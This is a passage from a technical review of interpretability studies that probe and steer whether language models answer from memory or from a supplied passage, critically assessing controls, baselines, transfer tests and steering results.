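As a control, they trained a probe on the first token of the prompt, which the model processes before the false object appears. The probe did no better than guessing. If it had succeeded, that would have meant the way the data was prepared revealed the label.

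The control can't rule out cues from later words, and an obvious one is how common the subject's name is. Subjects differ in frequency between prompts the model answers from memory and prompts it answers from the statement. A model usually has firmer knowledge of names it has seen often, so frequency may affect which source it uses. A probe might therefore be detecting how familiar the name is, and that cue could carry over from one group of relations to another. Tighidet and colleagues describe their result as a correlation.

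The 87% is also probably somewhat too high. It is the highest figure from many combinations of model, layer and word, and such a maximum tends to be partly luck when the results are noisy. Changing only the random seed moved the success rate by up to 11 percentage points.

### Training a probe without any conflict

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object to training probes on conflicts. They argue that when both sources are available, a probe may learn how the model resolves a disagreement rather than where an answer comes from. Their dataset, AttriWiki, makes only one source available at a time.

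The dataset starts from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o mini picked up to three names from each passage, and three prompts tested whether the target model could produce each name without being given it. If the model knew the name, GPT-4o mini removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If the model did not know the name, GPT-4o mini left it in the passage and removed another name instead, so that editing alone would not distinguish the two cases. The model then completes a cue at the end of each prompt, such as "The [description] is called ...". This process produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

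The main probe uses all the layers at once. It learns a weight α_l for each layer l, with the weights adding up to 1, and applies logistic regression to the blended vector:

h̄ = α_1 h_1 + α_2 h_2 + … + α_L h_L

Brink and colleagues report results as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The F1 score for a class is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of cases assigned to the class that belong there) and R is recall (the share of the class's cases that the probe finds). A perfect probe has a macro-F1 of 1, and a probe that always gives the same label has a macro-F1 of 0.33 on a balanced test set.

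The layer-weighted probe reached 0.91 to 0.92 on unseen articles when it read the vector at the first generated token, and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. A probe restricted to the final layer scored 5 to 9 points lower, and replacing logistic regression with a small neural network added only about one point. For the first generated token, the learned weights peaked at layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Mistral-7B and layer 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's peak was notably deeper than the other models', as it was in conflict detection.

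Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording carries some information about the label. Passages with unknown names more often contained terms like "born in" and "towns", while those with known names more often mentioned countries and nationalities. Still, the activations add a good deal of information beyond the text. The selection studies on conflicting prompts would be easier to judge if they included the same comparison.

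Without further training, the probe was 92 to nearly 100% accurate on SQuAD, where the passage contains the answer, and 96 to nearly 100% on WebQuestions, where there is no passage. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the correct label in this test was context for every SQuAD case and memory for every WebQuestions case. A rule that only checked whether the prompt contained a passage would score 100% on both.

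Brink and colleagues anticipated this and paired questions the model could already answer with unrelated passages. The probe attributed 92% of those answers to memory, so it isn't following that simple rule. When the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage, so it can't just be detecting whether the model knows the fact. Nobody can check these latter attributions against the answers, though, because both sources give the same one.

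The hardest test used passages in which the correct answer appears word for word but in an unrelated role. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe's accuracy dropped to 72%, and the neural network's to 54%, close to guessing. The probe evidently relies partly on whether the answer appears anywhere in the prompt. However, some of its apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, because seeing the answer in the passage could make the model more likely to produce it.

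The researchers then moved to real conflicts, using prompts like those of Tighidet and colleagues. The probe trained on AttriWiki had never seen a conflict, but it did better in all three models than a probe built by the earlier method:

| Model | Probe trained on conflicts (macro-F1) | AttriWiki probe (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.79 |

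This is good evidence that a probe can learn to identify an answer's source without examples of conflict. It is weaker evidence that such training is better than training on conflicts, because the AttriWiki probe also had the advantages of combining all the layers and reading the first generated token, while the earlier method read the last token of the prompt. The AttriWiki probe also lost its lead on questions about companies and products, which AttriWiki hardly covers. On those, it scored 0.63 in Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.76 for the probe trained on conflicts.

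Brink and colleagues also examined whether using the wrong source leads to wrong answers. When the passage was irrelevant and the model needed its memory, answers that the probe attributed to the passage were wrong up to about 70% more often than answers it attributed to memory. When the model needed the passage, relying on memory raised the error rate by about 30%. These increases are relative, so an error rate of 20% would rise to as much as 34% in the first situation and about 26% in the second. Many answers were wrong even when they came from the right source.

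### Which readings come before the answer

Some of the results above are not forecasts. A probe predicts the source only if it uses activations from before the model has produced any part of the answer. Activations at a generated token can already contain information about the outcome.

| Study | Where the probe reads | Has the answer begun? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | No | Best at layers 16–17 of 32 |
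| Shih and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | No | Authority direction separates the two outcomes |
| Tighidet and colleagues | Object, subject and relation in the prompt | No | Up to 87% success |
| Brink and colleagues | First generated token | Yes | Macro-F1 of 0.91–0.93 |
| Brink and colleagues | Last token of the name | Yes, the name is complete | Macro-F1 of 0.94–0.96 |

In AttriWiki, the first generated token is nearly always also the first token of the name. Once the model has written "Tai", a probe only has to check whether that matches something in the passage. This is useful for showing users where a finished answer came from, and Brink and colleagues describe their task as attribution. But their score of 0.96 doesn't mean that a probe can predict the model's choice that reliably in advance. Tang and colleagues' detector for reasoning models has the same limitation, since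 it classifies each token as the model writes it.

For probes that actually predict the source, "early" can refer to the layer or to the position in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues' probe works best about halfway through the computation of the first answer token, which leaves a program just enough time to stop the model or edit its activations before the user sees anything. The false object in Tighidet and colleagues' prompts comes earlier, before the model reaches the unfinished sentence. A probe that succeeded there would be detecting how persuasive the statement is or how well the model knows the subject, because the model doesn't yet have a question to answer.

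These predictions also concern very short answers. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments the model replies with only the answer, and in Tighidet and colleagues' prompts the next word is the answer. A chat model may write a sentence or two before it gives its answer. Lou and colleagues searched the first 256 generated tokens for each candidate answer and had to allow for responses that contained both. In such cases, a probe at the end of the prompt has to predict a choice that the model may not make until many tokens later.

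## Control and transfer tests of what the probes measure

A probe that distinguishes NQSwap's altered passages from the originals may be detecting a conflict with the model's memory, but the passages also differ in other ways. The Taiwan passage, for example, has been edited, makes a false claim, and uses a name where the model may expect a different one. A probe could reach 80 to 90% accuracy by detecting any of these differences or a mixture of them.

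A probe may well be detecting signs of editing, because passages with a swapped answer are often inconsistent. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* argues that the rest of such a passage still fits the original answer, and that models can use the mismatch to reject the new one. This would explain why models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time in Longpre and colleagues' tests but followed Xie and colleagues' fluent passages about 96% of the time. The two studies used different models, two years apart, so the mismatch may account for only part of the gap. But if it affects the answer at all, it must also affect the activations, where a probe could detect it.

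False passages are usually also the ones that contradict the model's memory, because researchers select facts the model knows and replace them with false claims. But when the model's memory is wrong, a true passage can contradict it, as did the one that correctly named the producer of *The Cardinal*.

Chance accuracy in the early layers doesn't rule out the editing explanation, because traces of editing, like signs of a contradiction, take several layers to reach the last token of the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) compared last-token vectors across short factual prompts in Llama-3-8B. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was about 0.9 in the early layers. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for facts the model recalled. Probing the altered name and the words just after it would be a better way to look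 for traces of editing.

### Crossing edits with knowledge

A cleaner experiment would independently vary whether the passage is edited and whether the model knows the fact. For a known fact, it could use the usual Germany passage and its Taiwan copy. For an unknown fact, it could use a passage saying that Ida Morrow founded the school in an invented village, and an edited copy that credits Tom Ashby but still describes "her" childhood. This edit is as clumsy as the Taiwan one, but it contradicts nothing the model has stored.

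Researchers would train the probe on known facts as usual, then apply it to the unknown ones. The scores below are invented, to show what each explanation predicts.

| What the probe detects | Known, original | Known, edited | Unknown, original | Unknown, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with memory | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Traces of editing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A name the model didn't expect | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

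All three explanations fit the first two columns, which are the only ones a standard experiment has. The obvious summary of the full design is the effect of editing on known facts minus its effect on unknown ones:

D = (known edited − known original) − (unknown edited − unknown original)

D is 0.8 if the probe detects contradiction and 0 if it detects editing. But D is also 0.8 if the probe detects unexpected names, because the model has no more reason to expect Ida Morrow than Tom Ashby. The score on the unknown original passage separates these two cases, since it is 0.6 if the probe detects surprise and 0.1 if it detects contradiction. Real results would probably be mixed. If unknown edited passages scored 0.4 and unknown originals 0.1, editing would account for 0.3 of the 0.8 rise on known facts.

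The table leaves out falsehood because a model can't recognise a false claim about a village it knows nothing about. Facts that the model misremembers would test for it. For example, a true passage that contradicts the model's mistaken memory of *The Cardinal* should score high if the probe detects contradiction with memory and low if it detects falsehood.

Most of what this design needs already exists. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which tests answers rather than activations, uses short passages about invented people and places and checks that the model answers questions about them only at chance level. It also edits passages to contradict facts that the model gets right without help. *Task Matters* (2025) counts a fact as known only if the model gives the same answer under every rewording of the question and also rejects the alternative. A looser rule would spoil the design by mixing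 ignorance with contradiction. For example, *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) labels a case "conflicting" whenever the model fails to answer correctly without the passage.

Another option is to keep the passage fixed and change the model. If one copy of a model has learned a fact through extra training and another hasn't, a passage that contradicts the fact conflicts only with the first copy's stored knowledge. A difference in the probe's scores then couldn't come from clumsy editing or odd wording, though it could still come from the model's surprise at the text.

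### Telling contradiction from novelty

Nobody seems to have run the full crossed design on passages. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, sorting single statements into familiar, conflicting and novel ones. The aim was to find out which new facts a model could safely learn, because training on contradictions damaged unrelated knowledge.

The familiar and conflicting statements came from CounterFact, a collection of true facts with false counterparts. A GPT model created the novel ones by rewriting real facts as fiction. For example, a sentence about Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue became "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan". The researchers ran each statement through GPT-2-small and summarised every layer's activations and gradients with a few statistics, such as the mean and quartiles. The gradients show how training on the statement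 would change the network. A simple classifier using both sets of statistics sorted 94.7% of statements correctly, where guessing would get about a third right. With activations alone, it reached about 91%.

Contradiction and novelty are therefore distinguishable, at least in a small model. But the classifier reached 98.3% without the model's internals, using only features taken from the output probabilities. It reached 85.2% with only four numbers, which recorded how strongly the model expected the words of the answer. Much of the difference between the classes could be in how unexpected the answer was.

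Some of the novel statements are also easy to recognise from their wording, such as the one saying that travellers can reach the Floating Academia of Zephyria "by navigating through the Cloud Realms". Each novel fact appears in only one version, so the experiment has no pairs to compare and cannot show whether a classifier responds to editing.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe may also succeed because it has memorised particular words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check for this. In its part-of-speech experiments, every word was given a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by learning which word goes with which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. Probes with hidden layers also did well on the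 random tags, so their high scores on real tags were less informative than those of linear probes.

For conflict probes, one could give each substituted name a random label and test the probe on new questions with the same names. If it scored 90% on conflict and 85% on the random labels, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and the 90% would be weak evidence that it detects conflict. A score of 55% on the random labels would make that evidence much stronger.

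High selectivity still wouldn't rule out the editing explanation, because a probe can detect traces of editing in the passage without memorising any names. Belinkov's review of probing also discusses baselines, including an untrained network, which suits this question better. A network with random weights has no stored facts for a passage to contradict. If a probe on its activations could still tell altered passages from originals, the probe would have to be using the text. If the probe failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because a random network may also be bad at moving information to the last token.

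### From question answering to code

Transfer tests check whether a probe has learned a general sign of conflict. If it has, it should work on material that shares neither the topic nor the wording of its training prompts. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that probes trained on knowledge-editing datasets also work on retrieved passages. In October 2025, Bae and colleagues tested transfer between less similar tasks, from factual questions to Python programming, using Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

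The factual questions ask for a country's capital or the winner of an Olympic event, and a sentence before the question gives a different answer. Some versions add a hint of recent change or an endorsement, such as an announcement by the country's president. For code, the model first solves a programming problem. The researchers then pick a function or operator from its solution and tell the model that Python has removed it, or that an identical function with a new name has replaced it. If the model still uses the original, they count the answer as parametric.

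The 8B model gave the remembered capital 99% of the time when the prompt stated a false one without further support. It followed the prompt 77% of the time on the Olympic questions. All three models mostly kept writing the code they already knew.

For each layer, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the residual stream at the first generated token. Within question answering, accuracy rose from about 67% in the first layer to between 97.6 and 99.4% in the last. Within code it reached 100% in the middle layers of all three models. They then tested the question-answering probes on code:

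| Model | Question-answering accuracy, last layer | Accuracy on code, same layer | Best accuracy on code, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 97.6% | 51.5% | 60.8% (layer 3) |
| Llama 3 3B | 99.0% | 46.8% | 60.2% (layer 2) |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.4% | 50.0% | 80.65% (layer 20) |

Bae and colleagues conclude that the models have no strong, general linear representation of conflict, though one begins to emerge in the larger ones.

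The abstract describes the 80.65% as accuracy in detecting conflict, but the methods section defines the label as the source of the answer. If the methods section is right, the probes could have reached their in-domain scores by recognizing the topic of the question. The 3B model nearly always answered capital questions from memory and Olympic questions from the prompt, so on the plainest statements, a rule that only told the two topics apart would be right about 96% of the time.

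The paper's appendix suggests a different label. It divides the prompts into "conflict" and "true" statements, and 67% of the question-answering prompts are conflicts. That is almost exactly the probes' accuracy in the first layer, as one would expect from a probe that always picks the larger class. The code set has 234 prompts of each kind, an even split that would be unlikely if the labels recorded the source, since the models mostly stuck to their original code. So the probes may have detected conflicting statements after all, but they may have done it from the prompts' wording. In the 1B model, the code probe was already 92% accurate at layer 1, which is probably too early for the model to have compared the prompt with what it knows about Python.

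The transfer scores near 50% are also weaker evidence against transfer than they seem. At many layers the accuracy is exactly 50.00%, which is what a probe gets on a balanced test set if it gives every prompt the same label. If every score on code shifted above the cut-off, the probe would label every prompt a conflict, even if it still ranked the prompts perfectly (an AUROC of 1.0). Bae and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether the signal is missing or the cut-off is misplaced.

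The same problem makes the 80.65% hard to interpret, since the cut-off could just happen to be in the right place at layer 20. That score is also the highest from 76 layers across the three models. With 468 test prompts, sampling noise would typically move a single layer's accuracy by only 2 or 3 points, so it can't produce a score that high. The neighbouring layers also do better than chance, with 63% at layer 19 and 73% at layer 21. But the two datasets could line up for reasons unrelated to conflict, and an accidental match can put accuracy above or below chance. In the 3B model, accuracy at layer 23 was 28.4%, so reversing the probe's answers there would have given 71.6%.

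Choosing the layer before looking at the code results would avoid much of this. If the researchers had picked the layer with the best question-answering score in the 8B model, they would have reported 50%. They could also have chosen a layer using prompts about removed functions, then tested it on removed operators. The study is weak evidence that the 8B model has a general conflict signal, and weaker evidence that smaller models lack one.

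### Whether truth directions follow the prompt or memory

A conflict probe might also work by detecting falsehood. Marks and Tegmark, among others, found directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones. Such a direction could reveal a conflict if it tracks the model's stored knowledge, since the claim that the United States fought Taiwan will then be classified as false. If it tracks the prompt instead, the claim may be classified as true once the model has read the passage.

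Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of OLMo-7B. One of their prompts asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. It then gives premises, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and calls each one correct or incorrect. Finally, it proposes an answer, and the probe uses the model's activations to estimate how likely that answer is to be true.

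Scores along the directions depended largely on the prompt. With a logistic-regression probe on Llama2-7B, proposed answers had an average score of 0.50 without premises. When the prompt affirmed the premises, the average was 0.92 for answers they supported and 0.10 for answers they contradicted. When the prompt called the same premises incorrect, these averages moved back toward 0.50, to 0.60 and 0.40. The labels would have made no difference if the model had relied only on its own assessment of whether the premises were true.

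Schouten and colleagues trained that probe on prompts with premises. When a probe was trained on prompts without premises, its output also shifted with the premises, though less strongly (0.78 and 0.24). In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the version trained to follow instructions relied more on the prompt's assertions than the base version did.

A conflict probe is therefore unlikely to simply reuse a truth direction. Llama3-8B followed most of NQSwap's false passages, and in those cases the truth direction may well have scored the false claim as true. But this is an inference from older models and different prompts, and nobody has compared the two directions in one model.

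The researchers also replaced the premises with unrelated ones or with random characters, neither of which should affect the answer, and compared the resulting change in the probe's score with the change caused by the real premise. For the probe trained without premises, the irrelevant text moved the score about as far as the real premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this relative effect. If truth probes react this much to meaningless changes in the prompt, conflict probes could well react to careless editing.

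### Recall and truth

Some probes that appear to detect truth may instead detect whether the model is drawing on stored information. Cheang and colleagues separated two kinds of wrong answer in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Some errors come from a real association, such as the one between Barack Obama and Chicago, which can lead a model to give Chicago as his birthplace. Others are fabricated, such as the answer that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland when the model has no stored information about her. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name. If the output changed a lot, the answer depended on what the model associated with that name.

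They then trained probes to tell correct answers from each kind of error. On Llama-3-8B, the last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.93 for made-up answers but only 0.69 for those based on a misleading association. The hidden states thus seem to reflect recall much more than truth. (The sorting procedure builds in some of the difference, but the researchers found the same pattern when they altered the activations directly.)

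A conflict probe could learn to flag any claim that the model fails to recall, which on a standard dataset would look the same as detecting contradiction. The unknown facts in the crossed design are especially important for separating the two. Failed recall affects source selection more directly, because a model that recalls nothing has little basis for giving an answer that differs from the passage.

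Cheang and colleagues also tried to detect the made-up answers using only the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, a baseline that most probe studies lack. This gave an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the probe, so most of the probe's performance can be achieved without looking inside the model.

### Predicting the source without a probe

Source-selection probes need the same comparison, because several features of the prompt already predict whether the model will answer from memory or from context. *Memory vs. Context?*, from September 2026, measured the effects of these features in 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Its basic prompt is a single false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question.

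Larger models tended to rely more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of remembered answers. Within one model, the type of fact can help predict individual answers, but size can't. On average, models gave the remembered answer to 58% of questions about official languages and only 7% of those about company founders. With equal numbers of these two question types, always predicting the more common outcome for each would be right about 75% of the time. Some of the difference between types arises because small models often hadn't stored the founders' names.

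The position of the false statement also mattered. Pythia-2.8B followed the statement in 41% of cases when it came right before the question and in 93% when 128 tokens of unrelated biology text stood between them. With the same filler, several Qwen3 and Ministral models followed the false statement less often.

The wording of the question had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital in the standard question-and-answer format, but did so in 95% of cases when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. On an even mix of the two formats, checking only for "Of course" would predict with 97.5% accuracy whether the model gives the remembered capital. Most probe experiments keep the format fixed, which prevents a probe from relying on such differences in wording, but it is therefore unknown whether the probe would still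 work if the wording changed.

Popularity is a less dependable predictor. Of the 31 models, 17 answered from memory more often for frequently mentioned countries, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and found that the effect of popularity depends on the conversation. Given a single contradicting sentence, four of the five models followed it almost regardless of how well known the subject was. When the model had already stated its own answer, popularity mattered in all five. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, then followed the contradiction for 85% of obscure subjects and 54% of famous ones.

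How often a fact changes might be another predictor, but the evidence is mixed. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models accepted the passage over their stored knowledge more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change regularly. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry had no predictive value, though that study used mostly stable facts about books and films.

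Some evidence suggests that a probe can add to such predictors. Brink and colleagues' probe beat text-only classifiers, though on prompts without a conflict, and Tighidet and colleagues' probe worked on types of fact it hadn't seen in training. A fair test would fit one classifier to the type of fact, popularity, position and wording, fit another to the same features plus the probe's score, and compare them on new questions from the same model. Without that comparison, a selection probe's 87% could come mostly from information that anyone can read off the prompt.

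## Experiments that edit activations to change the answer or its disclosure

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so researchers also edit the activations while the model runs and check whether its answer changes. If shifting an activation vector towards the "Taiwan" side makes the model answer Taiwan more often, the edited activations affect its choice.

Any large enough edit can change answers, though, because it disturbs every later layer, and almost any disturbance can change the outcome when two answers are nearly tied. Researchers therefore compare each direction with a random one of equal length. If steering changed 40 answers out of 100, the direction would explain very few of those changes if a random edit changed 35, but nearly all of them if it changed two. Checking which way the answers move also helps, because noise should shift some toward the passage and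 others toward stored knowledge.

### Steering between two conflicting documents

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) tried to steer both source selection and disclosure. They tested conflicts between two documents in two very small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma 3 1B, so the results may not carry over to conflicts with a model's stored knowledge or to larger models.

The questions come from FaithEval, a benchmark of how closely models stick to the documents they receive, and each comes with two documents that give incompatible answers. In one example, document 1 dates Ireland's independence to 1922 and document 2 to 1985. Assefa and Cho sorted Qwen's answers by the document they matched and computed the mean-difference direction from document 1 answers to document 2 answers. The best direction was at layer 13 of 24, with activations averaged over the tokens where the model states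 its answer. On new questions, it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.994. When they swapped the documents to check that the direction wasn't just tracking the true answer, which was normally in document 1, the AUROC was 0.997.

The separation was much weaker at the last token of the prompt and the first token of the response, so the 0.994 does not show that the outcome can be predicted in advance.

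To steer the model, they added the direction to the residual stream:

h′ = h + δ · RMS(h) · v

Here v is the direction scaled to length 1, RMS(h) is the root mean square of the entries of h, and δ sets the strength and sign of the edit. If h has 1,000 entries, δ = 3 would add a vector about a tenth as long as h. The edits covered activations at the last 32 tokens of the prompt and a few tokens around the start of the answer, using 100 new questions in both document orders.

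| Edit to Qwen 0.8B | Answers from document 2 | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | – |
| δ = +3 | 74.7% | 41 to document 2, 1 to document 1 |
| δ = −3 | 32.2% | 35 to document 1, 1 to document 2 |
| Random direction | 51.0–52.3% | – |

The percentages after steering exclude answers that didn't clearly follow one document. Nearly all the switches went the intended way, and the random pushes had almost no effect, so the direction clearly influences which document the model follows. But it doesn't fully control the choice, since only 41 of the 97 answers that originally came from document 1 switched.

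In Gemma, steering changed the source of 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 of 960 for random directions, and 27 of the 28 switches went the intended way. The effect is real but very small. The steering was also much weaker than in Qwen (δ = 0.05), which may explain much of the difference between the two models.

Assefa and Cho then looked for MLP neurons that contribute to the direction. In Qwen they found about 156, mostly in layers 11 to 14, whose combined contribution separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.934. Random sets of neurons from the same layers averaged 0.536. The neurons' signal was stronger when the documents contradicted each other than when the prompt held a single document, the same document twice, or a document and its paraphrase. Neither prompt length nor the number of documents therefore explains the stronger signal. The gap also remained on 55 questions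 for which Qwen, asked without documents, gave neither document's answer.

These controls concern the strength of the neurons' signal, not the steering. Subtracting or rescaling a direction based on the neurons barely changed Qwen's behaviour, so the evidence that the neurons influence the choice is much weaker than the evidence that the layer-13 direction does.

### Steering silent answers towards disclosure

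Qwen often did not mention the conflict, even when the prompt told it to describe any conflict before answering. A Gemini model judged 1,500 answers and found that 35.3% mentioned the conflict, including 22.4% in which Qwen also declined to choose between the passage and its stored knowledge.

Assefa and Cho computed a disclosure direction the same way, pointing from plain one-sided answers to answers that mentioned the conflict. It worked best at layer 17 when read just before the response begins, but its AUROC was only 0.77. In Gemma, too, the disclosure signal was weaker than the source signal and peaked later (layer 17 versus layer 12).

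The steering test used questions on which Qwen had ignored the instruction and given a one-sided answer. The reported results cover the 109 of these where Qwen, answering from memory, gave neither document's answer. A push at layer 17 made 20 of the answers mention the conflict, and a stronger push made 29 do so. Combining an even stronger push with a second direction at layer 23, meant to stop the model from settling on one side, raised the number to 46. Of these, 27 left the question open and 19 still favoured one document. For example, Qwen originally dated the first Pokémon game to 1989, as document 2 did. After a push at layer 17, it gave both documents' dates and concluded that the context couldn't settle the matter.

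A random baseline matters even more here than in the source-selection test. None of the 109 answers disclosed the conflict at the start, so any disturbance could only raise the number that did, and the same instruction produces disclosure about a third of the time on the full set of questions. The activation edits were also two to four times as strong as in the source-selection test. Assefa and Cho describe random directions as a control for this test but give no counts for them in the text, so disturbance alone may account for some of the 46 disclosures.

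They conclude that picking a side and mentioning the disagreement involve distinct internal states. The two signals are easiest to read at different layers and at different points in the response. The behaviours can also occur separately, since Qwen sometimes mentions the disagreement when it picks a side and sometimes does not.

One of their results complicates this conclusion. The layer-17 direction separated plain answers from those that left the question open fairly well (AUROC 0.85), but did poorly on answers that mentioned the conflict and still picked a side (0.62), so it may partly reflect whether the model picks a side. A sharper test would be to push activations along the source direction and count disclosures, then push along the disclosure direction and check which document the model follows.

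*Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result for conflicts with memory. Qwen3.5-9B corrects nearly all of the paper's false claims when they are presented alone, but often leaves them uncorrected when they are part of a routine task. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the uncorrected task requests from the average for the same claims alone. Adding this difference to a middle layer as the model wrote raised the correction rate from 0% to 58.2%.

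However, both sets of prompts contain the false claim. They differ in the surrounding task, which includes an instruction discouraging unsolicited comments. The direction may therefore represent whether a comment is welcome rather than whether the claim contradicts the model's stored knowledge.

### Moving answers between the passage and memory

In their steering study, Zhao and colleagues edited source selection in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. At the last token of the prompt, they removed features associated with one source and added features associated with the other. On NQSwap, this moved answers in both directions:

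| Model | Layers edited | Remembered answers, when steered to memory | Passage answers, when steered to the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12–15 | 22% → 44% | 42% → 69% |
| Llama3-8B | 13–16 | 27% → 48% | 43% → 78% |
| Gemma2-9B | 23–25 and 29–31 | 26% → 44% | 46% → 74% |

The main comparison is with other steering methods, not random edits. Some of those methods barely moved the answers, so not every edit produces this change. How far answers move depends on the set-up, though. When Lou and colleagues applied the same method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised remembered answers on NQSwap from 33.7% to 58.7%, but passage answers only from 49.4% to 52.7%. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) used only eight features and found that editing several layers worked better than editing any one feature, which suggests that no single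 layer determines which answer the model gives.

Zhao and colleagues also applied their conflict probe to Llama3-8B after editing layer 15 to steer the model towards its memory or towards the passage. Steering towards memory immediately made the probe worse at recognising prompts that contradicted the model's memory, and steering towards the passage made it better, although the prompts hadn't changed. The signal for conflict therefore overlaps with the signal for which source the model uses.

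One possible explanation is that the conflict probe partly detects the answer the model is about to give. In the probe's training data, agreeing prompts usually lead to the answer Germany, and contradicting ones often lead to Taiwan. Steering a contradicting prompt towards Germany would then make its activations look like those of an agreeing prompt. The experiment doesn't show that the answer changed because the conflict signal weakened.

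Lou and colleagues' own steering method gives another reason for caution. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they computed a direction from the difference in activations between a question alone and the same question with a contradicting passage. Steering with this direction could move answers towards either the passage or the model's stored knowledge, while directions from randomly split prompts had almost no effect. But a direction computed with agreeing passages, which involve no conflict, also worked. On their ParaConflict dataset, the conflict direction raised the share of answers from stored knowledge from 15.9% to 86.5%. The agreeing direction raised it to 72.6%, and a direction computed with irrelevant passages raised it to 74.0%. Across four datasets, the agreeing direction had between a quarter and four-fifths of the conflict direction's effect. Much of the effect of these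 edits may therefore come from changing how far the model relies on the prompt in general.

Bae and colleagues came closest to steering with the conflict signal itself, in an experiment on Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on conflicting ones. At best, steering changed the source of the answer 12.6% more often than a random baseline.

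### Using values the model produces by itself

Steering can push activations to values that never occur in normal use, so even when it changes the model's behavior, it doesn't show that the unedited model relies on the steered direction. To address this, Shih and colleagues swapped values between paired high- and low-authority prompts. They measured how far each prompt's activation vector extends along the authority direction and gave one prompt the other's value, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. They did this at eight layers, one layer at a time.

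Within a set of questions about colours, the effects of swapping in both directions added up to 68% of the gap in source selection between high- and low-authority prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. A complete exchange would total 200%, so the average swap moved Qwen's behaviour about a third of the way from one condition to the other. Random swaps had almost no effect.

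At least for colours, this gives better evidence than steering does that the models use such activations. On questions about what objects are made of, the direction learned from colours closed only 9% of the gap, while a direction learned from those questions closed 57%. The colour direction also represents authority rather than conflict.

### Passages that suppress recall

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that after a false written statement, models often rely more on memory if the question shows a picture of something than if it gives the name. When asked who made a work of art, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the remembered artist 4% of the time if the question named the work and 52% if it showed a picture. The gap varied greatly between models and types of fact, and it nearly vanished in Gemma-3-27B.

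To explain the gap, the researchers disabled MLP blocks in the early and middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-8B, five layers at a time. Earlier work had found that these blocks retrieve stored facts at the tokens that identify an entity. Disabling them shifted answers about pictured entities away from memory but had much less effect on answers about named ones.

The passage might already have suppressed recall for the named entities. Paraselli and colleagues tested this by preventing the entity's tokens from attending to the passage. Answers about named entities then shifted towards the model's stored knowledge, and restoring the MLP outputs from an unedited run reversed most of the shift. The passage therefore seems to affect the answer largely by reducing what the MLP blocks retrieve.

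With pictures, this suppression appears to come too late, because the model needs more layers to identify what the image shows. The researchers used back-patching to make that identification available earlier. They ran the model without a contradicting passage, took the vectors at the image tokens from a late layer, and inserted them into the first layer of a new run with the passage. The rate of remembered answers fell to near the level for entities that are named rather than pictured.

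These edits show that how early the model identifies the entity can affect whether it answers from the passage or from memory. They are weaker evidence for Paraselli and colleagues' view that attention detects the conflict. Blocking attention removes everything the passage contributes, and reading the passage could suppress recall even if the model never compares the passage with memory. The finding also seems inconsistent with the entity-flow study, in which both answers remained in the network, although a probe might still detect a partly suppressed answer.

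### Conflicts between two stored facts

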